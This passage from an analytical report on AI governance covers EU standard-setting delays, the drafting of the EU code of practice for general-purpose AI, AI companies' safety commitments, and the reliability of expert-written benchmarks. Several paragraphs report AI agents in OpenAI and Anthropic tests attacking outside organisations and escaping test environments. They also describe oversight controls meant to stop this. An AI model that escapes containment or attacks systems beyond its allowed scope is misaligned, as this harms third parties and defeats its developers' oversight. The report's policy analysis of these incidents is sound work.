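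The drafters' inexperience is another plausible cause of the delay, though nobody has published a measure of its effect. It is partly a result of wider participation. The Commission wanted more people who understood consumer protection and fundamental rights, and few of them had written a technical standard before. Training could reduce this problem without excluding anyone. The secretariat asked national standards bodies to support their new experts, but only in 2025, when the work was already late.

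The evidence for industry obstruction is the weakest. Simcoe's study of internet standards suggests that commercial conflict can slow a committee, and companies have money at stake in the AI standards. But outsiders can't study JTC 21 in the same way, because its minutes are confidential and, under its code of conduct, members should not reveal who said what except in the official minutes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company held up a clause to protect its product or because the clause was badly written. Publishing the minutes would help settle this, whether or not it sped up the work.

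### Would the proposed reform help?

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the law aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and could turn to other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could use interim outputs to help show that they comply, and the law would clarify the rules on common specifications. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the deadlines would be binding and the changes would save businesses €300 million a year. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

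A four-year process starting with a request in May 2023 would have produced standards in May 2027, two years after the first deadline and nine months after the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to begin. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by starting such duties a fixed time after the Commission cites the standards, but then a committee could postpone the law indefinitely by failing to agree.

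The proposal also tries to widen participation while speeding up the work. It would strengthen the obligation to include small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. At a hearing in March 2026, recorded by EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and other groups, a Commission official had already listed faster standards and better participation among the reform's main objectives. JTC 21's experience suggests that the two can conflict, at least until new members have learned how to draft. But in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the lobby group SMEunited warned that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation.

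Letting companies use interim outputs might have helped most with the AI Act, since they could have started preparing from a mature draft while the committee debated the rest. Stricter deadlines would probably do less, because the standards bodies already missed the deadlines they had for the AI standards. Ten months after the first deadline, the Commission still wasn't planning to write the rules itself.

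## Did experts drafting with 1,000 participants produce a code that AI developers follow?

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the EU used a different procedure to work out the details. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice in under a year, while about 1,000 participants, including companies, campaigners and academics, commented on their drafts. Many of the leading developers signed it. It is hard to tell whether they follow it, because the Commission could not enforce the duties behind the code until 2 August 2026 and had announced no findings by early December.

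### A code instead of a standard

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2025, only a year after the Act came into force. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the usual standards procedure would have taken too long, and that few companies had established practices for a standard to build on. Lawmakers therefore chose a code to serve until standards were ready. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the duties.

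The law also let the Commission write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the relevant article.

### Thirteen people with the pen

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to CSIS, it first leaned towards drafting in private but opened the process under public and political pressure. Academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the participants at the opening meeting in September 2024. Industry made up 21% and model providers 4%.

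| Version | Published | Written comments due | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Many open questions for participants |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | First examples of performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | – | 12 commitments, no performance indicators |

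Participants could also answer polls and submit questions at online meetings, but only ten people, chosen in advance, could speak at each meeting. The experts then wrote the next draft without the participants. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft came out three weeks after comments closed, so the experts had to deal with about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text.

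The final code came ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 but before the duties began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calls it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. That description is generous, because experts drafted the text and consulted the participants, who could neither write it nor vote on it.

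The developers did have one informal power, to refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some people in the EU had come to treat the big companies' signatures as the measure of success, so the companies could weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director. Campaigners could threaten to walk out, and at least one group did, but the code didn't need their signatures.

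### What changed between the drafts

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, uses insider interviews and companies' confidential lobbying papers to trace several changes.

One change concerned discrimination. The second draft divided risks into two lists. Developers had to assess the risks on the first, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, while the second contained "additional" risks for them to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the first list to the second, and the third draft made that change. Developers then had to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

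A reasonable argument for this change is that the rules on systemic risk are for the most capable models, while much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. The experts might have found this persuasive regardless of who argued it. But the timing fits the campaigners' explanation, and the change left more to the developers' judgement. The investigation was published in April 2025, so it doesn't cover the final text.

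The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. The earlier drafts would have required "copyright due diligence" when a developer bought a dataset, which might contain pirated novels. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, which might mean little more than asking the seller. However, the first draft banned collecting data from piracy websites, and the final code still bars collecting it from known ones.

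The first draft also proposed that independent experts help evaluate the riskiest models, and it included a question to participants about who would be a suitable evaluator. The lawyers Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that third-party audits went beyond the code's purpose. An insider told the campaigners that companies also resisted external evaluation, though far less than they resisted the copyright rules. The idea seems to have survived in some form, since ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that developers of very capable models are obliged to have outside experts test them.

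The final code has no performance indicators. An indicator might be the share of serious incidents that a developer reports within five days. The Act asks for indicators "as appropriate", and the second draft included some preliminary examples. MediaLaws reports that the Commission accepted their absence because implementation was at an early stage and the companies' capacities varied, and that it encouraged the companies to consider indicators later. It is unclear who wanted the indicators removed, but without them it is harder to tell how well a company is doing.

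Most of the documented changes therefore favoured the developers, with external testing and the piracy rule as exceptions. The campaigners were looking for places where the code had become weaker, so their examples are not a fair sample of all the changes. The fall from 18 commitments to 12 is also weak evidence that the code became weaker, because the experts could have merged several commitments into one.

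### Who got a hearing?

The main complaint was that developers had better access to the experts than anyone else. The developers had their own workshops from October 2024. About 350 other organisations were limited to the large online meetings, where, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, they could vote for each other's questions and react with emojis but not unmute themselves. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants, but insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that this didn't happen. Civil society got a workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said participants were told there that only minor changes were still possible.

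A European Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the procedure in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where it explains that developers got dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings because they were the code's "main addressees".

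That explanation is a better defence than the denial, because experts who want to require a test need to know whether developers can run it. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up the code, while everyone else may "support the process". Padova and Thess thought for this reason that developers, who made up only 4% of participants, had too small a role. Google complained privately in January 2025 that other groups heavily outweighed developers.

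Both sides could be right, because a group can be a small share of the participants and still have the most influence. But the developers' need for workshops doesn't explain why civil society had to wait for one until the third draft. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still described extra workshops for civil society as planned. Holding one in December would have taken little effort and given its participants a chance to influence more than the wording.

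Nemitz and Oueslati make the more serious accusation that the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the campaigners took their complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

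### Did the concessions win signatures?

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, including the six named above and Anthropic.

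Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. A business lobby had called copyright the "make or break" chapter, which may help explain why xAI rejected it but accepted the one on catastrophic risks.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of adoption because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models and requires nothing of many other signatories. Most of the well-known American developers and Mistral have signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have not.

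The developers' access to the experts may also have done little to persuade them to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory names eleven companies on the reported guest list for the workshops. Six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) were signatories in September 2026, and five (Apple, Hugging Face, Meta, SiloAI and Softbank) were not. Some of the five may have had little reason to sign, but Meta clearly had reason to. Nemitz and Oueslati report that it announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the final text. The third draft then softened several requirements, but Meta still didn't sign.

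Other companies had good reasons to sign regardless of how the experts had treated them. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhered to the code, which is more predictable for a company than defending its own method. Signing also required the least change from companies that already did much of what the code requires, so here too signatories may differ from non-signatories, as von Stein found with treaties.

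Whether concessions are worth making depends on how the law treats companies that refuse to sign. Suppose a strict code would cut some risk by 40 units if every developer followed it, but only 60% sign. A softer code would cut the risk by 32 units if every developer followed it, and 90% sign. Assume that signatories keep all their promises.

| Case | Strict code | Softer code |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that refuse do nothing | 24.0 | 28.8 |
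| The law makes companies that refuse achieve 20 | 32.0 | 30.8 |

The softer code is better if companies that refuse to sign the strict one would do nothing, but the strict code is better if the law makes those companies do half as much as the strict code would. The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. As long as companies expected the EU to enforce the law, the EU therefore had less reason to make concessions than the drafters of a purely voluntary standard would.

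### Do the signatories follow it?

The Commission has not published figures on how fully any signatory follows the code. The code requires developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework, and outside groups have scored some companies' frameworks, but a high score doesn't show that a company follows its framework. Outsiders can't see much of what the code requires companies to do, such as giving a risk team enough staff and computing power.

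The meaning of some of the requirements is still unsettled. The code's eighth commitment asks developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still addressing how to interpret this commitment, and offered a checklist for carrying it out. Before then, two people auditing the same company could reasonably have given different answers, which is another form of the inter-rater reliability problem.

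The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them by then. One set of questions went to leading developers and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that many companies were slow to meet one of the Act's simpler duties, but it doesn't show how many had signed the code.

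In July 2026, more than 700 AI agents from an OpenAI test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies are signatories of the code. On 6 November the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and what they had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

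Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a low number of reports may reflect either good safety or poor monitoring.

The attacks show that safeguards failed at two companies that had signed the code, but they don't show that the code itself failed. Nobody outside the companies has established whether they skipped something the code required, or did everything it required and their safeguards failed anyway, which would be a weakness in the code. There is also no way to know how many attacks there would have been without the code.

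The Act's scope is also disputed. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of annual sales and, in serious cases, order a model off the market.

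For now, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three research and advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission has started to do so by setting up secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

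### The code and the committee

The code and the high-risk standards put the same law into practice in the same years, so they are a closer comparison than most.

| | Code of practice | Standards for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | 13 appointed experts | A committee with members from more than 20 countries |
| What others can do | Comment | Comment, and vote through national bodies |
| Start | July 2024 | May 2023 |
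| First deadline | 2 May 2025 | April 2025 |
| First finished text | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Time from start to first text | 11 months | 37 months |
| Finished by October 2026 | The whole code | One standard |

The experts worked faster than the committee. They were also more open in one respect, since anyone could read three successive drafts, whereas the committee keeps its minutes and working papers confidential. More people took part in drafting the code, but civil society had less power over it. Consumer and trade union experts sit in the committee's working groups and can object to a clause before the text moves on. Their counterparts in the drafting of the code submitted comments, and the drafting experts decided what to do with them.

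It is too early to compare how well companies follow the two texts, because the high-risk duties haven't begun.

Several differences besides the procedure could explain the code's speed. The experts started after the AI Act was final, but the committee did not. The code's most demanding chapter applies to a handful of similar companies, while the standards have to work for hiring software, medical devices and much else. A harmonised standard also creates a formal presumption of compliance, and CSIS points out that a code can only have a similar effect. Less therefore depends on the code's exact wording, so its drafters could be vaguer.

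The eighth commitment suggests that the code was sometimes vague. This commitment covers much the same ground as EN 18286, the quality management standard. The experts finished their version in a third of the time the standard took, but it needed a checklist a year later. Some decisions about what the text requires were left until after publication.

The two groups also faced different consequences for being late. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission could have written the rules itself if the code had not been ready. The committee faced no such threat, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties instead. As in the Grand Canyon talks, the prospect of an imposed rule may have helped the code's drafters finish in time. But the EU may have kept to its date for general-purpose models only because the code was ready.

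## Do AI companies keep the safety commitments they helped to write?

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping the safety commitments they helped to write. They had more influence over these commitments than over the EU's code, where they could lobby the drafters and refuse to sign, and they wrote some of them alone. A few of the goal-setting experiments suggest that having a say makes people more committed to a goal. If that applies here, companies should keep these promises unusually well. The largest developers can show that they did most of what they promised the White House in 2023. But 8 of the 20 companies that later promised to publish a safety framework had not done so by the end of 2025, and the company with the highest-rated framework has since withdrawn its most demanding promise.

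| Text | Date | Where the text came from | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | A White House document that companies agreed to | 7, later 16 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Announced by the British and South Korean governments | 16, later 20 |
| Safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Each company wrote its own | 12 by December 2025 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Drafted by Meta's chief executive, with help from Nvidia's and from officials | 6 |

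It is unclear how much of the wording of the first two texts came from the companies.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In the 2023 document, companies made eight commitments, including to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights (the files needed to copy a model), pay outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated images and sound.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators, one of which is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator, ignoring leaks and press reports.

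The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 23%, but 17% fits the individual scores.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws.

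The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but companies that made no image or sound models passed most of this automatically. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team then settled the rest. If both had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the items, so 76% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to vague wording. For example, one indicator is whether a company takes steps to "protect children". Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

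The study also offers a rough test of whether companies keep commitments better when they helped to write them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September, when most of the text already existed, averaged 45%. Participation could explain this gap if the first seven influenced the wording, but so could the kind of company that signed early. Six of the seven were large developers that belong to an industry safety association, the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Several later signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights means little to them.

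### Why missing evidence isn't a broken promise

A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company might keep an excellent programme for detecting insider threats secret because the details could help a thief.

The scores show how few promises an outsider could check, but not how many the companies broke. A company that kept 80% of its promises and published evidence for two-thirds of those would score 53%, the same as a company that kept 53% and published evidence for all of them.

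High scores are ambiguous too, because some companies may already have been doing what they promised. Downs and colleagues suspected the same of states that comply with treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making such a commitment, what they did about it and whether they would have done the same without it.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If it couldn't do so, the company promised "not to develop or deploy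 a model or system at all".

Four more companies joined later, making 20. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names 11 of the 20 that had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. By December 2025 Nvidia had also published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), bringing the total to 12. No more than 12 of the 20 can therefore have met the deadline. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. The other six had published nothing similar: Mistral, Inflection, 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

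Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. METR also recorded what the 12 frameworks contained.

| By December 2025 | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Framework sets capability thresholds | 9 |
| Framework has conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Framework has conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Framework has both kinds of halting condition | 6 |

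Six signatories, fewer than a third of the total, had put both halves of the strongest Seoul promise into their own policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

The summit may have led to some of the 12 frameworks, but not all of them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. The other nine companies might eventually have published theirs without a deadline, but a public promise to two governments probably led them to do it sooner. Mistral is harder to judge because it has signed the EU's code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public hasn't seen.

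### Marks for promising

A company can publish a safety framework that promises little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They took most of the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Frameworks score higher for saying "we will" than for saying "we may consider".

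Anthropic scored highest with 34% and OpenAI got 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. No company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These marks are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to work out their procedures, and the researchers describe their own criteria as aspirational. AI companies' existing promises are a more useful comparison. A company that copied the best one on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

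The study grades what companies promise and does not check what they do. A company that writes an excellent policy and ignores it will score higher than one that tests its models carefully but publishes a vague policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

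The focus on wording also affects the ranking. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20% because Meta's framework is more explicit. On another scorecard, which counts a wider range of conduct, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every mark so that others can check it.

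Companies weakened some promises between versions of their frameworks, often without explaining why. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Nobody outside the company can tell whether xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and no outsider had to approve the change.

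### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company rewriting its own promise. It published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

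Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

1. It had found the capability levels hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished.
2. Governments had done less than it had hoped. It had expected clear evidence of danger to persuade them and other companies to act together.
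3. One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive also told *Time* that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

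One objection is that the pledge was meant for this situation. If the necessary safeguards were impossible, the old policy required Anthropic to stop until they became possible. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause can't slow a race if it lapses when rivals keep going, because every company can point to the others. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

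Anthropic's position is still more defensible than it sounds. If a careful company stops and the others don't, less careful developers may build equally dangerous models. Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and quietly defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It says it considered this and decided that it would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead it published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require when a company changes its approach. It is debatable whether the same clause excuses a company from the Seoul promise not to develop a model it can't make safe.

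The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will set public goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grade its own progress. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models, which outsiders will review in some circumstances. These reports could give the public more information than the old pledge did. However, Anthropic describes its new commitments as difficult but achievable, so it may score higher for keeping its promises on a later scorecard partly because it has promised less.

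### The trouble with holding the pen

Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken its pledge, because it changed the text before reaching the levels at which a pause looked likely. The particular weakness of self-drafting is that a company will keep its promise only as long as doing so is less of a burden than rewriting it.

Suppose a company promises three safeguards, which turn out to cost $50 million, $200 million and $3 billion. Rewriting the policy would cost it $500 million in lost trust. The company provides the first two safeguards and deletes the third from the policy. Anyone who then compares its conduct with its current policy will find that it has kept every promise, although the deleted safeguard may have mattered most.

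Other drafting procedures make such a change harder. A company that dislikes a harmonised standard has to persuade a committee to amend it, and one that dislikes a regulation has to persuade an agency or a court. Publishing every version with its reasons, as Anthropic did, at least makes it harder to retreat. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026, so tracking its commitments takes a lot of reading.

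Self-drafting also has advantages, most obviously speed. Anthropic published its first policy four months after the European Commission requested AI standards, and the first of those standards took until June 2026. Companies also know their own models and can write requirements that engineers can carry out. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards under its policy, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that having to comply made it develop better filters, at a reasonable cost.

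Anthropic's account of why it built the filters resembles the case of the English doctors who changed their prescribing after writing their own standards. It is some evidence that a self-written goal can motivate people, but it comes from the company itself, and there was no comparison group. Anthropic might have built the filters anyway, to avoid the scandal of a customer using its model to make a weapon.

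A policy that works for one company can also spread to others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's, and some companies later built similar filters. Once one developer has promised something and done it, the others can't easily claim that it is impractical. Lawmakers can then borrow from a tested text, as they did in California, New York and the EU.

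### Turning promises into duties

California's SB 53 partly addresses this weakness. METR quotes the law as requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company still chooses most of the content, but breaking its own framework now violates state law and can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

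California can enforce a commitment such as "we will not release a model that fails this test", but there is almost nothing to enforce in "we may consider delaying release". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, unless customers, investors or regulators press them to be specific. The maximum fine is also small for a company that spends billions of dollars on a model, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

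Anthropic's response shows another way in which a legal duty can fail to cover a company's most ambitious promises. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet such laws, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause, as a voluntary document. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Companies may well keep their legal promises modest and put more ambitious ones in voluntary documents, which they can't be fined for breaking.

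New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois' SB 315 concerns auditing. Even where companies have a legal duty to comply with their frameworks, a state can't punish violations it doesn't know about. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether it ran the tests it promised, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Stelling and colleagues could do from public documents. But an audit against a company's own framework checks only whether the company followed it, not whether the framework is strict enough.

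### The accord of September 2026

The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated the draft before a White House lunch, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials helped to shape it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

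The text fits on one page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of protection that each company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
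4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Some of this goes beyond what the signatories had promised before. On governance, which covers audits and board oversight, Anthropic's framework scored 49%, OpenAI's 35%, Meta's 15% and Google DeepMind's 12%. The text Zuckerberg drafted therefore goes further than his own company's framework did, which counts against the idea that companies only promise what they already do. The first layer also addresses recent, embarrassing incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside their test environments.

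However, the companies risked little by promising more, because the accord had no penalties and at first no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The accord itself states that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

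The third layer leaves a lot open because the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the provision a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules about who may audit could benefit her. Her question is still fair, because a company that picks and pays its own evaluator can avoid evaluators that ask awkward questions.

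Government officials followed up on 3 December, when they met all six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December 2026 the companies will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

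These dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, because they set a clear deadline, the end of December, for each company to have an auditor. Checking the auditors' work will be harder, because they could start a month before the standards for the controls exist. If each company writes its own standards, an honest auditor could find that a company fully meets a weak one.

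## How reliable are AI tests written by experts?

Experts write or check most of the tests available for auditing AI models, but many of these tests contain a lot of mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rechecked four well-known tests and found faults in at least 16% of the items in each. All four measure abilities such as solving mathematics problems, so experts could settle most of the right answers with careful checking. They often can't do this for safety tests, because they disagree about what a safe answer is.

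### How experts build a test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how to design a safety benchmark by building a small one about how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a better example of the later steps. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how Epoch built it.

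1. Define the concept. "Safe" is too broad to test, so Yu and colleagues narrowed it to the quality of a chatbot's replies to teenagers in distress. They judged quality on a scale with five parts, one of which covers empathy and understanding.
2. Write the items. In the mental health test, a teenager may state a problem openly, hint at it, hide it in a role-play or reveal it over several messages. For FrontierMath, more than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems with answers that a computer could check and nobody could easily guess.
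3. Check the answers. Other mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for mistakes and ambiguity. A reply to a distressed teenager has no single right answer, so Yu and colleagues checked whether their grader, an AI model, agreed with an expert. It did so on 77% of 30 sampled items, but with so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.
4. Set a human baseline. A score of 40% means little unless we know how people would do. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reply apparently from Epoch mentions a planned competition for this purpose. For the mental health test, the obvious baseline would be replies from trained counsellors.
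5. Keep some items secret. Developers might otherwise train their models on the answers, even by accident. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. The drawback is that outsiders can't judge how hard the rest are, as another commenter complained.

### How often are the items wrong?

FrontierMath is one of the four tests that researchers rechecked. Two others, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, test whether a model can fix or extend real software. The fourth, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects.

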